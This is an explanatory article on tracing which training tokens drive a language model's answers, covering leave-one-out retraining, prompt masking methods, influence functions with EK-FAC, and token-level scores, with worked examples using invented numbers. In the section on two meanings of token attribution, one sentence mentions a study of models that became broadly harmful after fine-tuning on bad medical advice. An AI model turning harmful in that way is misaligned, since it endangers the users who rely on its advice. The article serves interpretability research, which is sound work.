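# Tracing which training tokens drive a language model's answers: counterfactual masking and token attribution

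## What it means for a training token to drive an answer

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks one of the likely words, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it on an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights to make the words that actually came next more probable. Training data attribution estimates how much each piece of that text contributed to a given output. Most attribution methods score whole documents, but a document that states a useful fact usually contains a lot of other text, so some researchers score individual words.

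*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives a simple example. The team searched part of the training text of a 52-billion-parameter model for the passages that, by their estimate, most increased the probability of completing "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen and oxygen". The top passage is about hydrogen cars. It begins with the appeal of a car that emits only water, then has the relevant sentence, "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen (H2O)", and goes on to electrolysis, fuel cells and the price of batteries. Most of its words have nothing to do with what water is made of.

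The prompt and completion together form a query, the piece of model behaviour under study. Grosse and colleagues measure it by a single number,

f(θ) = log p(completion | prompt; θ),

where θ stands for the weights. Only the completion's probability counts. Whether the model would ever have come up with the words "Water is composed of" by itself makes no difference to f. Two more terms apply to the training passage. Its question prefix consists of the words that match the prompt, here "Water is composed of", and its passage completion consists of the words that state the answer, "hydrogen and oxygen".

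### How training uses each token

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. DeepSeek V3 has a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several.

During training the model makes a prediction at every position in the text. In the car passage it predicts "composed" from everything up to "Water is", then "of" from everything up to "composed", then "hydrogen" from everything up to "of". The loss adds up how badly these predictions went:

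L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and each term in the sum is that token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. (Many training programs average over tokens instead of summing. That changes the scale and nothing else.)

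The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats this on the next batch of text. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, so is the gradient. One term comes from predicting "hydrogen" after "Water is composed of", and a small step opposite to that term makes "hydrogen" more probable in that position. The model later uses the same weights to answer the query, so the step tends to make its answer more probable too.

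These contributions vary widely in size. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gradient from a token shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in that token approaches 100%. A passage that repeats a fact the model already predicts well therefore changes the weights very little, even though it states the answer outright.

### Every token has two roles

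It would be natural to identify a token's part in training with its own term in the loss. That leaves out half of what the token does. Once the model has predicted "hydrogen", the word joins the context from which it predicts "and", "oxygen" and everything after. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, call these the target role, in which the model learns to predict the token, and the context role, in which the model learns to use it. They make the distinction explicit by writing the text into the loss twice, as a context stream c and a target stream y:

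L(θ; c, y) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁; θ)

In ordinary training both streams are the same text, so each token always has both roles. Writing the streams separately lets an experimenter change a token in one without changing it in the other.

Suppose "hydrogen" is replaced with "helium" in the car passage. If the change is made only in the target stream, the model learns to predict "helium" after "Water is composed of", but still has "hydrogen" in its context when it predicts "and oxygen". If the change is made only in the context stream, the model still learns to predict "hydrogen", but must then predict "and oxygen" from a context that contains "helium". When Yuan and colleagues trained models on text corrupted in one stream at a time, the kind of wrong word that did more harm as a target did less harm as context.

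The word "Water" at the start of the sentence shows why the distinction matters for attribution. As a target, it requires the model to guess how a sentence begins after one that ended in "pure water", and getting better at that guess teaches the model very little about chemistry. The same word, used as context, ties the prediction of "hydrogen" to water rather than to air or steel. This contribution appears in the losses of later tokens, especially "hydrogen", and not in the loss at "Water" itself, so a method that scores tokens by their own loss terms will credit it to those later tokens.

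Most tokens serve, to some degree, both as answers to be predicted and as context for later predictions. "Hydrogen" is an answer word, but it is also context for "oxygen", which is easier to predict after "composed of hydrogen and" than without those words. The exceptions are the last token of a training sequence, which has no later token to help predict, and the first, which has no earlier text to be predicted from.

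### The counterfactual question

To say that a training token drove an answer is to say that the model, had it been trained without that token, would have answered differently, or at least with a different probability. In the notation above, testing this directly would mean training one model on the full text to get weights θ, training a second on the text without the token to get weights θ′, and comparing f(θ) with f(θ′). Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language summary of the Grosse study, instead frames the question as what would change if a copy of a training example were added. For small changes, the two versions are equivalent up to sign.

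The direct test is called leave-one-out. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training on the complete data, then retraining without each data point separately and scoring that point by the difference in performance. Statisticians have used it for decades. Its main limitation is that every score requires a training run.

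This limitation is severe for language models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that training a small model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens took 790 GPU-hours, or about ten hours on 80 processors. Scoring each token in a 512-token passage, the length of one that Grosse and colleagues analyze in detail, would take 512 such runs, or roughly 400,000 GPU-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the cost of training DeepSeek V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens at $5.576 million, so scoring the same passage for that model would cost about $2.9 billion. Even these estimates are optimistic, because two training runs on identical text can differ through the random order of the data and the random starting weights. One missing token could easily have an effect smaller than that noise, and detecting it would take many runs per token.

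Retraining is still useful on a small scale. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025), a review of the field's methods and uses, rates it as the most accurate approach and suggests using it on small models and datasets as a ground truth for checking methods that need less compute. For large models, researchers mostly rely on gradient-based estimates, and influence functions are the best known of these.

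Besides being expensive, leave-one-out can miss a token's influence when other tokens teach the same fact. If we remove one "hydrogen" from the car passage, the model will almost certainly still give the right answer, because the same sentence later mentions "pure hydrogen and oxygen gas" and a large training corpus surely contains the composition of water many times. This shows only that the other tokens are enough to teach the answer, and the removed token may still have taught the model something. Yu and colleagues make the same point about Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw, which may appear in dozens of differently worded articles.

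One remedy is to remove tokens or passages in groups. A more thorough one is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the effect of adding an item over all subsets of the other items. Zhang and colleagues note that n items have 2ⁿ subsets, each of which in principle requires its own training run. Twenty tokens would therefore require more than a million runs. Yu and colleagues instead avoid the problem of duplicates by training models on invented facts, so that the researchers' own documents are the only possible source of the answer.

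"Drive" has at least two reasonable meanings. A token may have pushed the weights towards the answer when training reached it, or the finished model may depend on it, so that the answer would be worse without it. The two probably coincide for a rare fact stated once. But when a fact is stated in many places, as the composition of water is, a token can push the weights towards the answer without the finished model depending on it.

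### Two things called token attribution

The phrase "token attribution" has two uses in the literature. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses it for tracing an answer to the preceding text in the model's input, and counts a prompt token as influential if removing it would substantially change what the model generates. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) uses it for tokens in the training data. It studies models that became broadly harmful after further training on bad medical advice, and scores each word of that advice by how much the training raised its probability.

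In the water example, if we delete "Water" from the prompt, a trained model must continue "is composed of", which could be about anything, and the probability of "hydrogen" presumably falls sharply. This test needs only one more run of the existing model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) observes that a prompt of n tokens needs n such runs. The test shows that the answer depends on "Water" in the prompt, but not where in training the model learned the link between water and hydrogen. If we instead delete "Water" from the car passage in the training text, the question is about a different model, one trained on slightly different text.

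The two kinds of score can differ. "Water" in the prompt may be essential to the answer even if no single occurrence of "Water" in the training text affects it. Training words with no counterpart in the prompt can also matter.

A training token's score also doesn't necessarily measure its leave-one-out influence. Masud and Parvez's scores measure how far training raised a token's probability, which one can compute without training a model on text that lacks the token. They caution that these scores are "not leave-token-out influence".

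### What "masking" can mean

Researchers test or estimate a word's importance by masking it, but "masking" can refer to four different operations. One involves the token's embedding, the list of numbers a model looks up for each token before any other computation.

| Kind of masking | What changes | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a prompt word | The trained model runs on the prompt without that word | All the weights, and so everything the model learned in training |
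| Loss masking | Training drops the token's own term from the loss | The token itself, as context for every later prediction |
| Token removal | A placeholder takes the token's place in the training text, and training drops its loss term | The surrounding tokens, with their positions and loss terms |
| Zeroed embedding | Zeros replace the token's embedding at the model's input | The token's position and its own loss term |

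Even the simplest of these, hiding a prompt word, can be done in more than one way. One can delete the word, which shifts everything after it, or keep its position and suppress it. Liaw and colleagues suppress it by gradually lowering the attention scores through which other positions draw on the word, and they note that the field has no agreed way of doing this.

Loss masking affects only a token's role as a target. If a developer masks the loss on "hydrogen and oxygen" in the car passage, the model isn't trained to produce those words at that point, but they remain in the context when it predicts "(H2O)" and the rest of the sentence. The later "hydrogen and oxygen gas" still counts toward the loss unless the developer masks it too. Rathi and Radford (2026), who filter medical text out of pretraining in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, warn that a model might still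 form useful internal representations of masked words that remain in the context.

Their alternative is token removal, which replaces the filtered word with a special placeholder token that carries no loss. This removes both roles, but it leaves gaps in the text the model uses to predict everything else. Unlike plain deletion, a placeholder preserves the text's length and the position of every other token, so the changed version stays aligned with the original. Yuan and colleagues mention this advantage in explaining their own use of replacement words. Of the operations in the table, token removal comes closest to the counterfactual in which the token had been absent, though a model can still learn something from the placeholder, if only that a word is missing.

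Setting a token's embedding to zero removes the token's identity as context but keeps it as a target, which is the reverse of loss masking. Grosse and colleagues use this method to estimate, from gradients and without retraining, how much a training word mattered as an input, though they write that they could find no satisfying way to define the erasure of an input token. A vector of zeros is an unusual input rather than a missing word, and a model's response to it may have little to do with how the model would have learned from a passage without the word.

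*Surprise Masking* (2026), a study of how to keep private data out of a model, compares five variants: masking the loss on the chosen tokens, blocking attention to them, doing both, reducing their contribution to the gradient, and removing every training example that contains one. The last variant would remove the whole car passage because of a single word.

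## Masking words in the prompt of a trained model

Hiding a prompt word takes by far the least compute of the four kinds of masking, because it leaves the trained model's weights unchanged. A researcher runs the model once with the word and once without it, then compares the probability of the answer.

The researcher first fixes the response R, usually one that the model itself wrote for the full prompt. If the model answered afresh after every change, it might word the answer differently each time, and there would be no single probability to compare. With R fixed, the model reads the prompt followed by R, and the log-probabilities of the response tokens add up to log p(R | prompt). The score of a word is the fall in this number when the word goes missing. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use this definition for any unit of text, whether a word, a sentence or a paragraph:

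sᵢ = log p(R | X) − log p(R | X without unit i)

Here X is the full prompt. A positive score means the unit made the response more probable, and a negative score means it made the response less probable.

Holding the response fixed can hide the influence of a word in the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If a researcher scores only the second sentence, the birth year in the prompt may seem not to matter, because the model can still read it in the first sentence of the response.

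### Two words with the same information

One-at-a-time masking fails when words duplicate each other. Take the prompt "Water, also known as H2O, is composed of" and the response "hydrogen and oxygen", with these invented probabilities:

| Words masked | Probability of the response | Log-probability | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | −0.11 | |
| "Water" | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "H2O" | 0.89 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
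| Both | 0.02 | −3.91 | 3.81 |

Neither word matters according to the single-word scores, yet masking both leaves the model with almost no information about the sentence's topic. Single-word scores can also overstate the effect. If the response needs two words together, masking either one has the full effect, so the two scores add up to about twice the real effect.

The simplest remedy is to mask more text at once. If we mask "Water, also known as H2O" as one phrase, we get the whole fall. This works only when the duplicates are adjacent. If a fact appears in two distant paragraphs, masking either one still leaves the fact in the other. The problem may be mild within paragraphs. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, Liu and colleagues found that the fall from removing a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the falls from removing its sentences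 one by one. To save time, they therefore score whole paragraphs first, then only the sentences inside the highest-scoring ones.

ContextCite instead masks at random, dropping each unit with probability one half. It records the probability p of the response under each of 32 or more masks, then fits a linear model that predicts log(p/(1−p)) from which units were present. Each unit's weight in that model is its score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to exactly zero, which suits the data because few sentences usually matter. On one question-answering dataset, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 95% of statements had six or fewer sentences whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. That is why 32 masks were enough for a document of 98 sentences.

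Random masks reveal redundancy because some of them remove both duplicates. A linear fit to the four log-probabilities in the water example gives "Water" and "H2O" scores of about 1.9 each. These scores are more informative than 0.02 and 0.01, but they wrongly predict that masking "Water" alone would lower the log-probability by 1.9. The ContextCite team suspects that a linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information, as in this example, and suggests checking its predictions on a few masks that were not used to fit it. The team also found lower correlations between predicted and actual effects when the units were single words. It suggests this may be because a statement can depend on many words, and because words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

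Shapley values work for prompt words as well as for training data. In general they add up to the total fall, and in the water example they also come to about 1.9 for each word. Computing them exactly again takes a separate run for every subset. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, avoid this by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor, for which exact Shapley values are quick to compute. For each token in a supplied document, they store the token and a numerical summary of the words before it. To explain a token in the response, they find the stored entries whose preceding words most resemble the response so far, and predict the next token by a vote among those entries.

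However, they are exact only for the stand-in, and the calculation doesn't use the language model's probabilities. A document token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the response token. The method can therefore find where "oxygen" occurs in a document, but it can't give the word "Water" a positive score for leading the model to "oxygen".

### Learned and decomposed approximations

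Two other methods avoid making dozens of masked runs for every answer. AT2, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed in their work on attention, learns once to predict the effect of masking. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that determine how strongly each position draws on each earlier one, and some heads are more useful than others for this prediction. When a model answered a question about the length of a football player's shortest field goal, one head concentrated on the distances "27", "21" and "25" in the text, while two others concentrated on seemingly unrelated words. AT2 gives each head a coefficient and scores each prompt token by adding up the attention it received from all the heads, weighted by their coefficients. To set the coefficients, the researchers made 32 random masks for each of 2,000 training examples.

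Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, start from a single large change. They score the fixed response twice, once with the original prompt and once with an end-of-sequence marker in place of every token under study. This gives a total difference ΔF. The method then works backwards through the network. At each operation it expresses the change in the output as a weighted sum of the changes in the inputs, using the slope between the two runs where ordinary gradients would use the slope at one point. If two inputs to a multiplication changed together, their joint effect is split equally between them. At the bottom of the network, token i receives

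Aᵢ = mᵢ · (eᵢ − e₀), with Σᵢ Aᵢ = ΔF

where eᵢ is the token's embedding, e₀ is the marker's embedding, and mᵢ is the slope that has accumulated on the way down. Because the scores must add up to ΔF, "Water" and "H2O" could not both come out near zero if masking them together had a large effect. But the equal split is a convention, and a token's share needn't match what would happen if we masked that token alone.

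| Method | Cost of explaining one answer | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AttriBoT | One run per unit, plus one; shortcuts, including the use of a smaller model, cut this more than 300-fold at best | A small model's ranking, cut to the top half of the sources, kept 90% of the important ones |
| ContextCite | At least 32 runs, which can go in parallel | Correlation of 0.77 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects on 16 random questions, with 256 masks each |
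| TokenShapley | A search through the stored document tokens | Found the human-labeled source passage in 91% to 93% of cases on one dataset and 82% to 85% on another |
| AT2 | Less than half the time of one run, after training that costs about 64,000 runs | Roughly level with ContextCite's approach using many masks |
| DeltaTrace | Two forward runs and one backward pass | Recovered 88% of the relevant tokens in variable-tracking puzzles, against 77% for the earlier method FlashTrace |

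The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods. A method that matches human labels has found text that supports the answer, but the model may not have used that text. In a causal test, Xiao and colleagues removed the top-ranked sentences from news articles and measured how much the log-probability of a Llama-3 summary fell. It fell by 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 masks and by 1.01 for TokenShapley. ContextCite has an advantage here because it fits its scores to measurements of this kind. DeltaTrace's accuracy varies a good deal by task. When the task was to retrieve eight hidden items at once and the method could select only 10% of the tokens, it recovered 14% of the evidence, which was still the best result of the seven methods tested.

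### Recall from the weights and reading from a passage

The same fall in log-probability can mean different things. The prompt "Water is composed of", on its own, doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to produce it from its weights. Masking "Water" removes the cue for the fact, but the fact is still in the weights, and another cue, such as "H2O", would retrieve it.

Now suppose the prompt also contains a passage saying that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen. Masking "hydrogen and oxygen" in the passage may remove the answer from the prompt, but the score might still be close to zero because the model can fall back on its weights. It could not do this for a fact it never learned, such as a number in a private document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn users that a sentence that plainly supports the answer can get a low score if the model knew the fact from pretraining. The passage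 and the model's memory are redundant in the same way as "Water" and "H2O", except that no prompt mask can remove the memory.

Question words matter in a third way when the prompt includes a passage. Liang and colleagues give an example prompt that mentions both the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton. The phrase "the author of the play" determines which of them the question is about, so masking it can change the answer even though both names remain.

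Researchers separate reading from recall by building prompts in which only one source is available. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) first test whether a model can name a person or place without the relevant Wikipedia passage. If it can, they delete every mention of the name from the passage, so that the model must recall it. If it can't, they leave the name in, so that the model must read it. They then train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to distinguish the two cases. Its score reached 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording helped distinguish the cases but was far from sufficient.

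Familiarity is a confound in this design. The model knows every name it recalls and failed to recall every name it reads, so the classifier could be detecting whether a name is familiar. That is less likely to be the whole explanation because the classifier also did well, without retraining, on other data where the prompt's text contradicts facts the model knows. Familiarity alone would not reveal the source in those prompts.

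A document that contradicts what a model learned in training can help show whether an answer came from the document or the model's weights. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave models one-sentence documents before asking questions such as what the capital of France is. A model that answers "Tokyo" when given "The capital of France is Tokyo" has evidently used the document, while one that answers "Paris" when given a sentence about snow has used its weights. If the document correctly names Paris, the answer alone can't show which source the model used.

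Afendulev and colleagues asked models about the source of their answers, altering each model's stored internal state between the answer and that question. Deleting the document's part of the state, or replacing it with a different document's, never changed the reply. Copying in the state that another run had built up while processing the same question and answer changed the reply in every eligible case, on all four models. The reply therefore depends on something left over from the answering process. They leave open whether this records that the model used the document or only that a suitable document was available. They also included only runs that began with the expected answer and the expected reply about its source, so the result doesn't show how often such replies are accurate in general.

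### Masked text is unlike normal text

Every score so far assumes that the masked prompt fairly represents the prompt without the word. But "is composed of" with no subject is unusual text, so the probability may fall either because the model lacks information or because the input resembles little of its training data. Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a text says that John lives in Boston and Charlie lives in New York, and then that "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John.

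Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unnatural masked text is to a model. They called a sentence abnormal if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences in a set of movie reviews, then altered 10% to 50% of the words in each review. For a general-purpose version of Google's Gemma model, with words chosen by three attribution methods, the share of abnormal sentences was:

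| How the words were altered | Abnormal sentences |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 20% to 81% |
| Blocked attention to the words | 63% to 81% |
| A "mask" placeholder | 93% to 99% |
| New words from a trained editor model | 1% to 11% |

The damage had little effect on a Gemma model fine-tuned to classify these reviews, with at most 2.3% of cases abnormal under any treatment. So the problem varies by model and is worst for the general-purpose models that people usually want to explain. Masking a single word in a long prompt presumably does less harm than altering up to half of a short review.

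An obvious repair is to fill the gap with plausible words. Input marginalization uses a second language model, BERT, to predict the missing word. It averages the classifier's output over the predictions, weighted by their probabilities, and compares this average with the original output to score the word. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that if the hidden word is easy to predict, BERT mostly restores it, so the score is close to zero however much the classifier relied on the word. In a review that called a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.98. The word's score was near zero, and it stayed there when the researchers randomized the classifier's weights. The same would happen to "oxygen" in "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", even though that is the word we'd want to test.

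Earlier work had rated input marginalization above methods that replace a word with zeros or with a marker for an unknown word. Pham and colleagues traced this to the test, which used BERT to replace words, as input marginalization does. They added plain deletion to the comparison, and under a test that deleted words, deletion came first and input marginalization last. A fairer test removes the top-ranked words from the training and test sentences, retrains the classifier, and measures how much accuracy it loses. With 10% of words removed, accuracy fell to 74.6% when the words were ranked by deletion and 76.2% when they were ranked by input marginalization, so the words ranked highest by deletion were slightly more important. At higher rates the two methods did not differ significantly. The bias toward methods that replace words the same way the test does also matters for newer results, since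 some of DeltaTrace's tests mask words with the same end-of-sequence marker that the method uses to compute its scores.

However, Pham and colleagues found that filling gaps improved LIME, a forerunner of ContextCite that masks about half of the words at random, in the tests that involved retraining. They note that LIME's masking often leaves large grammatical errors for the filler to repair.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh address this by replacing the masked words with ones that should change the answer. They train an editor model to complete a masked sentence so that it fits a given label, for instance turning a positive review negative. An attribution method picks the 10% of words it ranks as most important, and the editor replaces them. If the classifier doesn't switch to the new label, the share of words replaced rises in steps of 10 percentage points, up to 50%. A better attribution method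 should need fewer changes. On movie reviews with the fine-tuned Gemma, choosing words by the size of their gradients required masking about 34% of the words on average, compared with about 45% for random choice. The general-purpose Gemma was harder to explain. The best method needed about 41%, and on a set of news articles no method consistently beat random choice.

This procedure tests attribution methods but does not itself score each word. The researchers have tried it only on classification, and they caution that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier. A comparable edit for a factual question might replace "Water" with "Ammonia". The new prompt would read naturally, but the fall in probability would measure only the difference between "Water" and "Ammonia", which is narrower than what "Water" contributes.

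### Noise between identical prompts

Scores can also change when the text stays the same. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) examines methods that estimate how much one token in a model's solution to a problem affected the outcome. They return to that token and have the model continue from there. The software can either resume from the internal state it stored the first time or feed the same text in again and recompute the state.

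The researchers ran each estimate three times, twice from the stored state and once after re-feeding the text. At least one run gave a nonzero score at 636 positions. Of these, 77 (12%) had a nonzero score only after re-feeding, and 18 (3%) had one only in the second run from the stored state. The extra discrepancies after re-feeding reflect both the recomputed state and the different way the software groups requests when it has to process all the text again.

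Scoring a fixed response is probably less vulnerable, because the model writes no new text that could diverge. But a drop of 0.01 or 0.02, like those in the water example, could still be noise. Scoring the unmasked prompt several times would show how much the score varies when the prompt stays the same.

### Why prompt scores don't identify training text

A prompt score depends only on the weights and the prompt. If two different bodies of training text produced the same weights, every prompt score would be the same for both, even if different passages had taught the model the fact. Causal tracing, which intervenes on activations inside the network, also takes the finished weights as given.

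So masking "Water" can't show whether the model learned the fact from the passage about hydrogen cars or from a chemistry textbook. To find that out, a researcher has to change the training text, for example by removing a phrase from the passage, or estimate what such a change would have done to the weights.

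## Dividing a training passage's influence among its tokens

Grosse and colleagues estimate the effect of a phrase in the car passage without retraining the model. They first estimate how much the whole passage changed the query's log-probability, which is the passage's influence score, then divide that score among the passage's tokens. They calculate the score from how the trained weights would shift if the passage counted slightly more in training.

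### The influence score

Suppose training finds the weights θ that minimize J(θ), the average loss over N passages. Now give one passage z some extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Setting ε = 1/N adds a second copy of the passage, and ε = −1/N removes the one already there. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new weights θ(ε) satisfy

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

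Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move. The chain rule then gives the rate at which the query's log-probability f changes:

I(z) = df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This is the influence score, I(z). Adding a copy of the passage should raise f by about I(z)/N, and removing it should lower f by the same amount.

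The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The negative training gradient is the direction in which the passage pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the weights. The same push moves the weights much less in directions that would raise the loss on many other training passages than in other directions. The query gradient then converts the change in the weights into a change in the answer's log-probability.

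In an invented model with two weights that don't interact, the passage pushes each weight with strength 2, and f rises by 1 for each unit increase in either. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, the influence is 2/10 + 2/0.1 = 20.2, nearly all of it through the second weight. Multiplying the two gradients without the curvature would give 4, half from each weight. Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, a documentation page for an open-source attribution library, describes the formula as roughly a "preconditioned gradient similarity search", where "preconditioned" refers to the inverse curvature matrix.

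The derivation assumes that training reached a single best setting of the weights. Language model training usually stops earlier, and many settings may fit the data equally well, in which case H has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which is computed by treating the model's outputs as linear in its weights near θ and so never has negative curvature. The positive number λ, called damping, adds a little curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. In the two-weight example, λ = 0.1 would cut the influence from 20.2 to about 10.2.

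With these changes, the score estimates how the finished weights would shift if one reduced the loss on the passage while penalizing any move away from the current weights and from the current outputs on the training data. This is a more local change than a new training run, and this team did not test how well it matches retraining.

### What EK-FAC replaces

G has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 52 billion weights, it would have 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it far too large to store or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces G with a much smaller approximation. It does not change the query gradient or the training gradient.

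It first treats different weight matrices as unrelated, which sets every entry of G that links two of them to zero and leaves one block per matrix. Even so, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries. The gradient for any single weight in the layer is the product of an input value and the gradient at the output that the weight feeds. An earlier method, K-FAC, assumes that these two quantities vary independently, so it can compute the whole block from two much smaller tables, one for the inputs (1,000 by 1,000) and one for the output gradients (4,000 by 4,000).

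The eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC reduces some of the approximation error. K-FAC uses the two tables to determine 4 million directions in which the layer's weights can move and to estimate the curvature along each one. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature from actual gradients. To apply the inverse to a vector, it divides the vector's component along each direction by the measured curvature plus λ.

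The theory behind G requires these curvature measurements to use next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, which introduces some randomness. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that repeating an EK-FAC computation with the same settings sometimes gave different results, and they think this sampling is probably the cause.

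Grosse and colleagues also restrict the calculation to the weights of the MLPs, the parts of the network that process each position separately. They hold the attention weights and embeddings fixed. MLPs contain most of the weights, and earlier work had located factual knowledge there, but they accept that the restriction probably misses some influence.

The curvature estimate is a one-time cost for each model. For each query, the researchers compute

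v = (G + λI)⁻¹∇f(θ)

once, and the influence of any passage is then −v · ∇L(z, θ). Most of the cost lies in the gradients of the candidate passages. Computing them for the entire training text would cost as much as pretraining, so the team either narrowed the search to 10,000 passages that shared words with the query or stored compressed versions of v for many queries and used each passage's gradient for all of them. The calculation is expensive even for small models. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, needed about an hour on 16 GPUs to score 100,000 documents for one prompt, on a model with a billion parameters.

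### Two ways to divide the same total

The loss is minus the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so the influence of a passage is also a sum with one term per predicted token:

I(z) = Σₜ v · ∇log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Each of these terms divides further, because the model uses the same MLP weights at every position. To predict "hydrogen" in the car passage, the model applies these weights at "Water", "is", "composed" and "of", and attention carries the results from the first three positions to "of", where the model makes the prediction. Changing the weights would change the prediction through all four positions, and the gradient is the sum of the four effects.

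Each piece of influence belongs both to a position where the model used its weights and to a token whose prediction was affected by that use. The table below shows this for "Water is composed of hydrogen", with invented numbers.

| Update position | Predicting "is" | Predicting "composed" | Predicting "of" | Predicting "hydrogen" | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
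| "is" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "composed" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "of" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Column sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Six of the zeros would appear for any model, because processing a token can't affect predictions the model has already made. The others come from the simplifying assumption that, in this example, only learning to predict "hydrogen" helps with the query.

Each row sum, which we can call a position score, measures how much the query gains from the part of the weight update that arises at that position. It is the simplest token score in the paper by Grosse and colleagues, and most of the paper's colored heatmaps show it. Here "of" has the highest score, 4, although the word has nothing to do with chemistry, because the model has to produce "hydrogen" at that position.

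The column sums give the target score, which measures how much each token's own loss term contributes to the passage's influence on the query, counting the resulting updates at every position in the passage. All 8 units go to "hydrogen". Dropping that token's loss term while leaving the word in the text would reduce the passage's influence to zero, so the target score is a gradient-based estimate of the effect of loss masking.

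Both scores add up to the same total, and neither measures the effect of removing "Water". The 3 in the row for "Water" covers only the updates that arise while the model processes that word. The 4 in the row for "of" probably depends on "Water" too, because attention has carried information about it to "of". Measuring the word's contribution as context requires changing the input.

### Scoring every token at once

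The obvious way to compute target scores is to calculate a separate gradient for each token, or 512 gradients for a 512-token passage. Grosse and colleagues found a shortcut. The target score of token t is v · ∇log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), which is the rate at which the token's log-probability changes as the weights move in the direction v. One can measure such a rate by taking a small step. Let θ′ = θ + αv, where α is a small number. Then

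target score of xₜ ≈ [log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ′) − log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)] / α

One run of the model over the passage gives the log-probability of every token, so two runs, one with each set of weights, give all the target scores. In the invented example with α = 0.01, if the log-probability of "hydrogen" rises from −2.00 to −1.92, its score is 0.08/0.01 = 8.

The step from θ to θ′ makes the model slightly more likely to give the query's answer, and the training tokens with high target scores are the ones that become more probable as a side effect. The reversal works because G is symmetric, which makes the passage's effect on the query equal to the query's effect on the passage.

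Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, base their attribution method on this reversal. They train one copy of the model for ten steps to make a generated sentence more likely, and another for ten steps to make it less likely. Their curvature estimate is much cruder, with a single number per weight. A training token's score is the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under the two copies, so it has no sign. For a generated sentence that described ancient Rome as a civilization "centered on the city of Rome", the top training passage contained the same phrase, and the words in that phrase had the largest differences. Repeated wording is an easy case, and Berdoz and colleagues say they haven't established that the highlighted tokens play a causal role.

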